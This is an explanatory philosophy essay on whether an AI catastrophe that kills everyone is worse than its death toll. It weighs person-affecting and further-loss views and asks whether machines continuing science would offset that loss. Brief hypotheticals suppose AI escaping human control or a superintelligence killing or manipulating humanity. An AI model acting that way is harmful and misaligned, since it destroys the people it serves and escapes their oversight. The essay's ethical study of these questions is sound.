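# Scientific progress and the survival of existing people in AI catastrophes

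## Lives and future knowledge as separate losses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, may one day be able to kill everyone and to do scientific research without people. An AI catastrophe could kill existing people, the roughly eight billion alive now. It could also end knowledge creation, the continuing discovery of new truths in science and mathematics by people or machines. Either loss could happen without the other, so it makes sense to ask how bad each would be and how much of one we should risk to avoid the other. Earlier writing on human extinction mostly did not need to address this question.

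There are four possible outcomes:

- People survive and science goes on.
- People survive and science stalls. A war might throw the survivors back to subsistence farming, for instance, or a world government might forbid research for good.
- People die and machines continue science.
- People die and science ends.

Someone who cares only about lives will be indifferent between the last two. If only discovery matters, machines that continue science are preferable to living people who have given it up, but few would accept that ranking without a good deal of argument. Most of the disagreement lies between these positions.

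Until recently, people had little practical reason to think about machines continuing science after human extinction. A nuclear war or plague that killed everyone would also have stopped science, because libraries and telescopes can't make discoveries without scientists. Another species might have evolved high intelligence and started again, but perhaps only after millions of years, and nobody could plan around that. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it is no longer far-fetched to suppose that they could do much of the rest of science. To do it without people, AI would have to be self-sustaining, meaning able to keep its own power, hardware and research going with no human labour. If people died before such AI existed, the machines would presumably run down and science would stop.

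### Whose loss, and what kind of value

The moral standing of future people is hard to determine because whether they are born depends on what happens to the people alive now. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, the person-affecting intuition is that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. If everyone dies next year, the people who would have been born in the following century never exist, so on the usual reading, extinction has not made things worse for them. For most purposes, a person-affecting view of extinction is therefore about the interests of the eight billion people alive now.

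On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for any existing person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives total utilitarianism as the standard example. This theory holds that the goodness of a state of affairs is the sum of the welfare in all the lives ever lived. Suppose that eight billion people die tomorrow and a hundred billion beings with equally good lives replace them. Total welfare would be higher than if the eight billion had lived to old age and left no descendants. Philosophers developed person-affecting views partly to avoid such results. But an impersonal view need not be about welfare. Someone could hold that a universe is better if minds keep making discoveries, and count that as a reason in itself against extinction.

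This brings in a further distinction, between what has value in itself and what has value as a means. Medical research plainly has value as a means, since it keeps people alive and well. Many people think that knowing how the universe began is also valuable in itself. How much is lost when people die and machines continue science depends heavily on which kind of value one has in mind. Knowledge that matters only because it helps people is worth nothing once there are no people to help (or other beings who could use it), while knowledge that matters in itself may keep its value, although one could doubt whether a discovery has any value if no conscious mind understands it. The distinction also applies to people. Anyone who valued human beings only as a means to science would have no reason to mourn them once machines did it better, but hardly anyone believes that, and on every view considered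 here the lives of existing people have value in themselves.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

People in these debates use "extinction" for different events, so two people who both oppose it can still disagree about whether it would matter if machines replaced everybody. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, complains in Salon (2023) that most people take the word to mean the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, while an influential group of futurists means something else by it. Torres calls the disappearance of the species "terminal extinction" and reserves "final extinction" for the case in which the species disappears and no successors take its place. Here, the simpler phrase "human extinction" replaces "terminal extinction" and means the death of all human beings, whether or not anything succeeds them. "Final extinction"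 means human extinction that leaves no intelligent successor, biological or artificial. A "successor" here is an AI or a population of AIs that continues civilization after humans are gone or no longer in charge.

"Existential catastrophe" is a wider and less settled term. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts with the obvious definition, the extinction of the human species, and amends it to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life (sentience is roughly the capacity for experience). She adds "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. She drops the reference to the human species because its replacement by some other kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the new beings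 had the intelligence and sentience that make humans morally special.

Even this leaves out events that seem about as bad. Greaves lists a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population survives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns. She therefore turns to definitions based on value, which say that an existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, or of the value one could reasonably expect it to have. Most of that value usually depends on how many people will live and how well. But she allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could in principle count, and the permanent end of science would be an obvious candidate.

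| Outcome | Human extinction? | Final extinction? | Existential catastrophe, as Greaves uses the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive, science goes on | No | No | Usually not, though a permanent dictatorship could qualify |
| People survive, science stalls | No | No | Possibly, if the stall is permanent and takes much of the future's value with it |
| People die, machines continue science | Yes | No | Depends largely on whether the machines, or beings they create, are sentient and live well |
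| People die, science ends | Yes | Yes, unless a successor survives that does no science | Yes, if premature extinction is very bad |

An AI takeover that killed all eight billion existing people might therefore not be an existential catastrophe, while a permanent end to research might be one even if it killed nobody. The term is meant to pick out losses spread across the whole future, and Greaves says explicitly that the harm in the event itself, though very large by ordinary standards, is not the main thing she has in mind. A figure for "existential risk" is therefore a poor guide to the chance that people now alive will be killed. She also points out that people disagree about whether premature extinction would be bad. Person-affecting theories may not imply that it would be, and neither may theories that put relieving suffering far above creating happiness. Some writers think that an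 early end to humanity would be a net gain because of what humans do to other animals.

### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument that extinction is worse than its death toll alone would suggest comes from the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between that war and the one that kills everyone.

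Parfit thinks that most people would call the step from peace to the 99% war the greater one. If deaths are what counts, they are right. With today's population, that step would kill about 7.92 billion people and the remaining step about 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large. Parfit believes that the step from 99% to 100% is "very much greater" because he counts lost time rather than deaths. He notes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, civilization so far would have taken up a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion is just over 0.4 seconds.) Killing the last 1% might prevent all the rest of that history.

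Parfit then gives two reasons for minding this, held by two groups who would agree about very little else. Classical utilitarians, like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would consider destroying mankind by far the greatest conceivable crime, because it would so vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", namely the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world-wide community. They think the highest achievements matter most, and they expect those achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics pursued without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. He called it the least advanced of the arts and sciences, so it might have the furthest to go.

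Both reasons assume that the 1% who survive the smaller war will rebuild, an assumption Parfit marks with the word "may". Suppose that they never do, and that their descendants farm for a million years without resuming scientific research. A utilitarian can still count the happiness in all those lives and say that the survival of the last 1% made an enormous difference. Someone who cares about the ideal goods has much less reason to say so, at least as far as science goes. The two groups therefore agree about the wars only if futures with more happiness also contain more discovery.

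AI separates the loss of lives from the loss of future knowledge in another way, because machines might carry on with science after everyone had died. In both of Parfit's wars, science needs human survivors. If machines took their place, a utilitarian would need to know whether the machines were happy, or capable of happiness at all. Someone who values the ideal goods would need to know whether theorems proved by machines count among the highest achievements. Even if they do, the other ideal goods may not follow. Machines might finish physics, for example, but a just world-wide community would have no members. Parfit did not settle these questions in 1984 because his argument did not depend on them.

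### Sagan's count of what extinction destroys

Philosophers were not the first to write about this subject. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, the journalist Jonathan Schell argued in 1982 that nuclear war threatened unborn generations as well as living ones, and compared the self-destruction of such a young species to infant mortality. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) quantified the idea in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*. He reported calculations that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet, which made human extinction seem possible, whereas earlier estimates had gone no higher than several hundred million deaths. Some people had replied that the difference was only one order of magnitude, from hundreds of millions of deaths to billions, but Sagan thought it was far greater.

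He assumes a constant population, an average lifetime of about 100 years, and another ten million years of human existence, which he takes as typical for a successful species. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes. Multiplied by the world population at the time, a little under five billion, it gives about 500 trillion future people. By this measure, extinction is about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

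The total depends on loose assumptions. The essay in The New York Review of Books puts the lifespan of a typical mammalian species at one million years, which would cut the figure to 50 trillion. The billion years that Parfit allows would raise it to 50 quadrillion. The conclusion holds across this range for anyone who counts future lives fully, but the size of the number doesn't matter to anyone who thinks that people who never exist have lost nothing. Sagan offers the count conditionally, saying he would include it if he had to measure extinction in numbers.

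Sagan then names other measures of the loss: culture and science, the planet's evolutionary history, and the meaning of the lives of our ancestors, who had all helped to give later generations a future. He lists science separately, so he did not regard it as covered by the 500 trillion lives, but he gives no figure for it and no way of weighing it against them. Lives can be added up, but nobody has found an agreed unit for counting discoveries. Estimates limited to what can be counted tend to leave science out, so its absence is hardly evidence that it is worth little.

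### AI as a danger and a protection

Later work has been more optimistic than Sagan about humanity's survival after a nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* is discussed in the New York Review of Books essay, thinks nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction. He estimates the existential risk over the next century at one in a thousand from nuclear war, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in ten from AI that escapes human control, which is the largest single share of a total of about one in six. These are Ord's considered judgements, made before current AI systems existed, and they estimate the chance of existential catastrophe, not the chance that everyone will be killed.

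AI can cause a catastrophe, but it can also help prevent one, for example by speeding up the design of vaccines against an engineered disease. The transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from launching advanced AI. The background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, which people continue to face while they wait to launch advanced AI. Even without a catastrophe, existing people die of disease and old age during the wait, and faster medical science could save some of them.

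What to do about this depends on what one thinks could be lost. One view is that extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering involved. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the view that humanity has begun work worth continuing for its own sake, with science as the main example. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, hold that future generations outweigh both the people alive now and the progress of science. Some writers start from the interests of the living and conclude that people should accept some risk of being killed by AI in return for a good chance of longer and healthier lives. Others think that AI successors could carry on science and civilization, so that the death of humanity, though terrible for the people who died, need not end what humanity was doing.

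## The view that the deaths are the whole loss

Torres sorts opinions about extinction by distinguishing the event of going extinct, which has victims, from the state of being extinct, which has nobody in it. On an equivalence view, human extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, which can involve harms such as deaths and suffering. On a further-loss view, the state afterwards is also bad, for instance because future lives never happen or science stays unfinished. Pro-extinctionists think the state afterwards would be better than our continuing to exist, because human suffering would stop or because people would no longer damage the rest of nature.

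Nearly everyone in the three groups thinks that killing people is bad, although a few radical environmentalists have called for it. Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases. An equivalence theorist would call this the worst possible catastrophe, but only because no other could kill so many people. A further-loss theorist would also count the loss of the future, and might think it many times worse than the deaths. Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing but still think the world was better afterward.

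Suppose the superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last person dies of old age about 120 years later. Equivalence theorists would have no objection, further-loss theorists would still see a disaster, and pro-extinctionists would welcome this outcome. If the superintelligence instead killed everyone instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists would disagree among themselves. Followers of Epicurus hold that death does not harm the person who dies, so they would find little wrong with the outcome. Others hold that death harms people by taking away the years they would have had. Torres accepts a qualified equivalence view and thinks preventing extinction matters a great deal because extinction would probably involve suffering and death.

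### Why no one loses by never being born

The case for the view starts from the idea that a loss must be a loss to someone. An undiscovered theorem has no interests, so it cannot lose anything. The same is true of people who are never born, including the mathematician who would have proved the theorem in 2300.

The philosopher Johann Frick has defended part of this reasoning, the idea that, other things equal, an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. Another philosopher, John Broome, calls this the intuition of neutrality. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, set out Frick's reasons before disputing them. One is that most people see a strong reason not to have a child whose life would be miserable, but no reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy. Another is that nobody deciding whether to build a crash barrier counts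 the descendants of the people it would save, even though the descendants' total well-being could be far greater than that of the people saved. Neutrality also helps avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one.

Beard and Kaczmarek think that we leave the descendants out of road safety because we have no idea how their lives will go. When we do know something, as with genetic research meant to spare future people from disabilities, we count the benefit to them. A more serious difficulty they point out is that if happy lives add nothing and miserable lives make things worse, then a future much like the present is bad on balance, because some people in it will be miserable and the happiness of the rest can't make up for it. Someone who accepted this would have abandoned the equivalence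 view for pro-extinctionism. Ignoring miserable future lives as well would avoid this result, but would imply that a future in which everyone suffers is no worse than one in which everyone flourishes. An equivalence theorist therefore has to explain how happy lives can offset miserable ones even though we have no reason to create happy lives.

### The contractualist argument

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this moral theory, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one asks what objections individuals could raise to it. Scanlon allows only objections that rest on a person's own reasons, so many small complaints do not simply add up to a large one. He also rules out appeals to impersonal values.

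In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

On her account, the reason about the unborn fails because nobody can raise it. If people follow a principle that permits them not to create some particular person, X, and they don't create X, then X never exists and bears no burden. She also argues that X had no interest in existing, because existence makes it possible to have interests and is not itself one of them. She adds that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, since even everyday acts affect who is born later.

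The loss of civilization fails as an objection because it appeals to an impersonal value. No particular person has a complaint simply because physics will remain unfinished. A living physicist might be distressed that nobody will finish her work, which is a personal reason and could count among the psychological traumas, but she has a much stronger reason to object to being killed. On this account, launching an AI that one knows will kill everyone is plainly wrong because of what it does to the people it kills, and the loss of the centuries of research that would have followed doesn't make it more wrong.

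Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They draw on a posthumous paper in which Parfit argues that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Under his Wide Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have. Suppose we can create a happy person, Ann. If we don't, nobody is worse off, but we have passed up an outcome that would have been good for her. Beard and Kaczmarek think we may owe her a justification for that.

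Beard and Kaczmarek compare Ann with someone whose life would be so bad that it was worse than nothing. Most people think that creating this person would wrong them, so a benefit or burden can matter morally even when it comes from existing at all. A contractualist can answer that the miserable person would exist to complain, whereas Ann, if we don't create her, would not. Beard and Kaczmarek think this merely assumes that only people who bear burdens have any standing. They respond to the worry that nearly every act would become wrong by suggesting that the claims of possible people get less weight, so that a large benefit to someone who might exist need not outweigh a smaller one to someone who does.

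They concede that a contractualist may legitimately say that potential people have no claims, and argue only that the theory does not require this. Finneron-Burns's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about who can have a complaint, which her opponents can reject without giving up contractualism. But even if future people do have claims, a scientific discovery would still count only through its benefits to someone, such as the pleasure that people in 2300 would take in it.

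### What science is worth on this view

An equivalence theorist can value science very highly. It matters to patients whom a new drug cures, to people who enjoy learning how stars form, and to researchers who have given their careers to a problem. If the survivors of a war never returned to research, they would lose these benefits, and on a person-affecting view that is a serious harm to them. But if everybody dies, no people are left to benefit from the knowledge, so on this view it makes almost no difference whether machines continue the research.

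A small exception concerns people who want their work to continue after they die. If getting what one wanted can benefit a person even after death, a mathematician killed by an AI would gain something if the AI later proved her conjecture. An equivalence theorist could accept this because the benefit would go to an existing person. But it is debatable whether the dead can benefit from anything, and the mathematician would surely rather have lived.

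A harder challenge is that people may value humanity itself because of what it can do. Frick argues that humanity has value in itself, and mentions our capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and scientific knowledge. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that it matters whether this value belongs to human beings or to something beyond them. One can cherish the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting to build more sphinxes. If we may treat human beings the same way, respecting their value gives us no reason to create more of them, and humanity may die out. Frick does not intend that conclusion. Finneron-Burns says humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. If the value belongs to the capacities instead, humanity in that sense could in principle continue without any human beings, and the argument would no longer be an argument for keeping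 people alive.

She also imagines a virus that leaves everyone alive but takes away their ability to reason. People who care only about Parfit's ideal goods should think this no better than extinction, since science and art would end either way. An equivalence theorist would call it a terrible injury to eight billion people but would usually think it better than killing them, provided their lives were still worth living. That verdict seems more believable, and it counts against the idea that human life matters only for its achievements.

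### The two worlds

Torres uses a thought experiment to isolate the disagreement. World A contains eleven billion people and World B contains ten billion. The same sort of catastrophe kills ten billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone isolates the disagreement less well, because the second war also kills more people.

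On an equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and causing World B's would be no more wrong than causing World A's. Further-loss theorists think World B's catastrophe is far worse, because the survivors in World A can have descendants and resume research. Many people will probably agree with them.

Equivalence theorists can explain some of this reaction. People dying in a disaster may take comfort in the thought that their families, countries or work will go on, and the people in World B lose that comfort if they know that nobody will survive. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that people who knew extinction was near would become detached from much of what now gives their lives value. A geologist halfway through mapping a mountain range, for example, might see no reason to finish. Living people suffer all of this, so an equivalence view can count it.

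To remove this effect, suppose that the catastrophe comes without warning and kills its victims at once. The equivalence theorist must now say that World B's catastrophe is no worse. There is even an argument that World A's is worse, because besides killing ten billion people it harms the billion survivors, who lose their families and most of their economy. The survivors may still have good lives, but the catastrophe made those lives worse than they were before. Anyone who finds this verdict unbelievable has a reason to look for a further loss, though the example doesn't show whether that loss is the missing generations or the missing science. One way to find out is to imagine that machines in World B carry on all the research that World A's survivors would have done. If World B's catastrophe then seems less bad, one must care about the science to some extent. An equivalence theorist would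 say that nothing important had changed.

### An ending that everyone chooses

The equivalence view is more attractive when nobody dies early. Suppose everyone makes a free and informed choice not to have children and is content with the result. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, yet he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". An equivalence theorist will ask who the victim is. Acts that are harmless individually can do harm together, as when each boat takes a few fish and the fishery collapses, but then somebody goes hungry. It is hard to name anyone who suffers when everyone is childless by choice.

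In a real case, the last generation would grow old with no younger people to nurse them or grow their food, unless machines could do the work. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks that being born is always a harm, still accepts that creating some new people might be justifiable to make the end less miserable. Some people might also want children, or have projects that need successors, and so would not be choosing extinction. On the equivalence view, extinction is permissible only to the extent that these harms are absent.

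In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to let humanity go extinct would wrong the earlier people who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Their principle is that if someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, in the reasonable belief that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, failing to promote that good wrongs the person who made the sacrifice. The objection is clever because Kaczmarek and Beard grant that a wrong needs a victim and find victims among the dead.

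Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died to free her country, for example, may already have achieved what she died for, even if its people later choose to have no children. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that existence is an important benefit. In a rejoinder, Kaczmarek and Beard read her as also claiming that obligations do not follow from what would make a sacrifice worthwhile. Even if Kaczmarek and Beard's principle is sound, it gives only limited support to continuing science, because some people have given up a great deal for future knowledge but most researchers have not.

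### What lay people think

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to laypeople. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. In deaths alone, the first difference is four times as large. The researchers described people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

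The researchers ran the full experiment with 1,251 British and 855 American participants, who each saw either the plain version or one of four variations. In one variation the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The fourth described a future, if humanity survived, that would be very long and better than today in every conceivable way, with no war, crime or depression. Two smaller groups, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, saw only the plain version or the one with the very good future. The researchers found the 71 through social media groups on existential risk and a newsletter from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

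| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.*

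In the plain version, most ordinary participants gave answers consistent with an equivalence view. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilization results fit that explanation, although the rise for sterilization in the American sample was not statistically significant. In both large samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and the researchers suggest that more people might agree if they thought carefully about it. An equivalence theorist could object that telling people to remember the long-term consequences hints that those consequences ought to count, which is the point in dispute. Even with the hint, about half the British participants and six in ten Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

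The answers about the very good future fit the equivalence view less well. If people who are never born lose nothing, it shouldn't matter how happy they would have been, yet most participants thought it did. But participants also read in this version that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version did not mention. Some may therefore have been reacting to the loss of knowledge as well as the loss of happy lives, and the experiment can't separate the two.

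In later surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. They did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said extinction would be bad, as did 70% of a Chinese sample. Fewer than one in ten in each sample thought it would be good. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. On average, they considered extinction bad even without suffering, and worse if it was painful.

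When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues for society, preventing extinction came below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Counting only deaths would not explain this ranking. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, an enormous toll on any view.

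These surveys were about extinction in general. Some of the questions mentioned advanced AI, but only alongside other possible causes such as nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. Coleman and colleagues leave to future research whether people would answer differently about a single, concrete cause. None of the questions described machines carrying on after everyone had died, so it remains unknown whether people who regret the loss of human progress would regret it less if AI continued the work.

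## The view that science is worth continuing for its own sake

Some of the American survey participants who said extinction would be bad because all human progress would be lost may have meant only that people would miss out on the benefits. Others probably meant that progress also matters for its own sake. For example, someone might think it would be a pity if nobody ever found out whether there is life elsewhere in the universe, even if the answer never cured a disease or made anyone happier. Parfit described people with this attitude, who care about Sidgwick's ideal goods more than about happiness, but he gave them only a few sentences and did not say where the value comes from.

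### Knowledge as a good in itself

One basis for this view is perfectionism, the theory that certain human excellences are good in themselves, whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. Plato and Aristotle defended versions of it. In *Value Theory*, Thomas Hurka (2014) contrasts it with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good, and desire theory, the view that a person's good consists in getting what they want. Perfectionists count knowledge, difficult achievements and moral virtue as goods alongside pleasure or, in some versions, instead of it.

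A well-known argument against hedonism uses the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine stimulates the brain to give the user the illusion and pleasure of any activity. A user might feel the excitement of discovering the structure of DNA without having discovered anything. If pleasure were the only good, a whole life on the machine would be ideal, but most people would refuse to plug in. Hurka thinks this is partly because the user has lost touch with reality. Knowing something requires beliefs that match the world, and achieving something requires making the world match a goal. Someone on the machine does very little of either. Hurka also mentions Freud, who refused painkillers at the end of his life so he could think clearly.

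According to Moore's (2024) summary of his Oxford lectures, Hurka ranks the value of knowledge by how general it is. A belief is more general the more objects, times and places it covers, and the more other things its holder uses it to explain. Someone who understands gravity and can use it to explain tides and orbits therefore has more valuable knowledge than someone who has counted the apples on a tree. This view puts fundamental science near the top, but it only ranks knowledge and does not supply the unit Sagan lacked for counting discoveries.

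Hurka also counts every instance of knowledge, not just the first discovery. On this view, a million students who understand evolution add a great deal to what Darwin achieved. A society that had given up research could still contain much of this good, because each generation would learn what earlier ones discovered.

Perfectionism alone does not show that the end of science would be a further loss. In the first of the Oxford lectures, Hurka (2024) describes knowledge and achievement as goods that make a life better. An equivalence theorist could agree and add that people who are never born have no lives to make better. One could argue that there is a further loss because the world is better for containing more lives rich in knowledge, but this means giving up neutrality about creating people. The alternative is to argue that science has value as a shared project, beyond what it adds to the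 lives of the people involved, an idea Knutzen develops.

### Humanity's unfinished business

Knutzen starts from a 1978 remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them. He wanted humanity to continue anyway, because its "biological and spiritual adventure" had been exciting so far and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. He considered this a personal preference that others were free not to share. Knutzen wants to find reasons for it that others should accept.

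If Knutzen succeeds, philosophers who think that adding happy people doesn't make the world better could still think extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. Knutzen himself suspects that bringing a happy person into existence benefits that person, and that this gives us at least a weak reason to do it. So unfinished business is probably one of several reasons he thinks extinction is bad.

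The argument depends on how human culture accumulates. Chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago, whereas each human generation can start from what the last one knew. Progress was slow at first, and our ancestors took about a million years to get from one style of stone tools to the next. Relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old, and Knutzen thinks it is not credible that we are near the end of what we could find out. He doesn't claim that progress is guaranteed, and he accepts that the future could turn out badly.

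He then separates moral goods from nonmoral ones. Moral goods, in his rather narrow sense, make life together decent and just, such as fairness and freedom from exploitation. Nonmoral goods, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, make life worth living. Feeding everyone may matter more than sending another probe into space, but it is no reason for humanity to continue, since nobody would go hungry if nobody existed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason. So although justice may be more urgent, Knutzen thinks that only nonmoral goods can explain why there should be people in the future. That excludes moral progress, which Sidgwick counted among the ideal goods.

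Knutzen singles out science among the nonmoral goods because it has a goal, which he describes as the systematic comprehension of nature. We can get closer to this goal even if we never reach it because nature is partly incomprehensible or our minds are too limited. He doesn't think art has a goal of this kind, so although we can ask whether people should continue to make art, it hardly makes sense to ask whether they should finish it. Picasso is supposed to have said, after seeing the ancient paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

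Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value from progress-value. Something has perpetuation-value if it is good for it to continue, as with happiness or music. A project has progress-value if it is good to complete it or get closer to completing it, which requires a goal worth reaching. Counting the grains of sand on a beach has a clear end, but nobody would regret extinction for leaving the count unfinished.

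Mathematics is harder to fit into this scheme, because there is no last theorem and much of pure mathematics is not about nature. One could say that it makes progress towards understanding without ever being complete, or that it is more like art and has perpetuation-value. Knutzen does not discuss mathematics.

Nobody alive now will see science finished, but Knutzen suggests that its completion can still matter to us. He compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. Only the last runner crosses the line, but the whole team wins, including the runners who died long before. A technician who calibrated a telescope in 1950 has a share in what astronomers later discovered with its data. But Knutzen warns that it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because of one's own tiny contribution. A person who contributed nothing can still hope that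 the work goes well.

### A longer future or a more inventive one

All this could still be about well-being, since science usually makes people better off. Knutzen thinks the value at stake is meaning, which he distinguishes from well-being. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argues that a life can be meaningful without being especially happy. Parents want their child's life to have meaning, but few would want as much meaning as possible if it meant giving up everything else that is good for the child.

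A future can be meaningful for the individuals living in it or for humanity as a whole. Suppose that in a million years people have gone as far as they can in science and everything else. They may still have friends, make music and enjoy thinking about the quantum world, so their individual lives could be full of meaning. But nothing new would be happening in the history of humanity. Knutzen is interested in this collective kind of meaning, and he tests whether it is separate from welfare by asking us to choose between two futures with the same average welfare. In one, humanity lasts longer but its culture never amounts to much. In the other, humanity dies out sooner but reaches its full cultural potential.

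Suppose there are two possible futures, and every generation in both has eight billion people, all with equally good lives. The long future has 10,000 generations, whose physics never gets far beyond Newton's. The short future has 1,000 generations, who arrive at a unified theory of all the physical forces and find out how common intelligent life is in the universe. A total utilitarian has to prefer the long future, because it contains 80 trillion lives rather than 8 trillion, and so ten times as much welfare. Someone who cares only about average welfare has no preference. Neither does someone who cares only about existing people, as long as those people fare equally well in both.

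Knutzen thinks that the short future is more meaningful and that this is some reason to choose it, though he doesn't say it is the better choice overall. He also isn't recommending short futures as such, because in a second example the longer future has more progress, while a shorter one has a much larger population and more total welfare. If it can be reasonable to give up some welfare for progress in cases like these, then progress must have some value apart from welfare.

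It is easy to imagine the choice incorrectly. People with better science would presumably have better medicine too, but by stipulation they are no better off. If Hurka is right that knowledge itself makes a life better, the inventive generations must even be worse off in some other way for average welfare to be equal. The preference may also depend on the numbers. Someone who prefers the short future when it contains a tenth as many lives as the long one might change their mind if it contained only a millionth as many. Knutzen does not say how much welfare a given amount of meaning is worth, and lists this among the questions he has not answered.

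Owen Clifton raises a related objection to adding up happiness. A dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, for example by having far more people. Yet extinction seems terrible if it prevents a utopia, but not if it prevents a dystopia. In his paper, which Queen's University announced, Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity can explain why extinction is bad. Like Knutzen's choice between futures, the example suggests that people care about what future generations do as well as how much happiness they have.

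### Wanting humanity to last without wanting progress

One can also want humanity to survive without thinking that it needs to reach some goal. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be appalled. Few would say that it didn't matter to them because they wouldn't be there, or add up the joy and suffering that the asteroid would prevent to decide whether its arrival was good on balance.

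Scheffler's main example of work that people would then lose interest in is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value would lie in helping large numbers of people over a long time, so the asteroid would leave little reason to look for one. The same is true of much other science. He is less sure about theoretical physicists, who might carry on as before. This may depend on why they do physics. If understanding the universe improves a life, as Hurka believes, it is worth having even for a month. A physicist who mainly wanted to contribute something for later scientists to build on would have less reason to continue.

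Scheffler grants that it is unsurprising when people abandon a goal they know is out of reach. He finds it more striking that they are normally happy to work towards goals that won't be reached until after they die. A cancer researcher may expect to die before there is a cure and still work contentedly, provided that other people will carry on the work. She seems to see herself as a runner in a relay.

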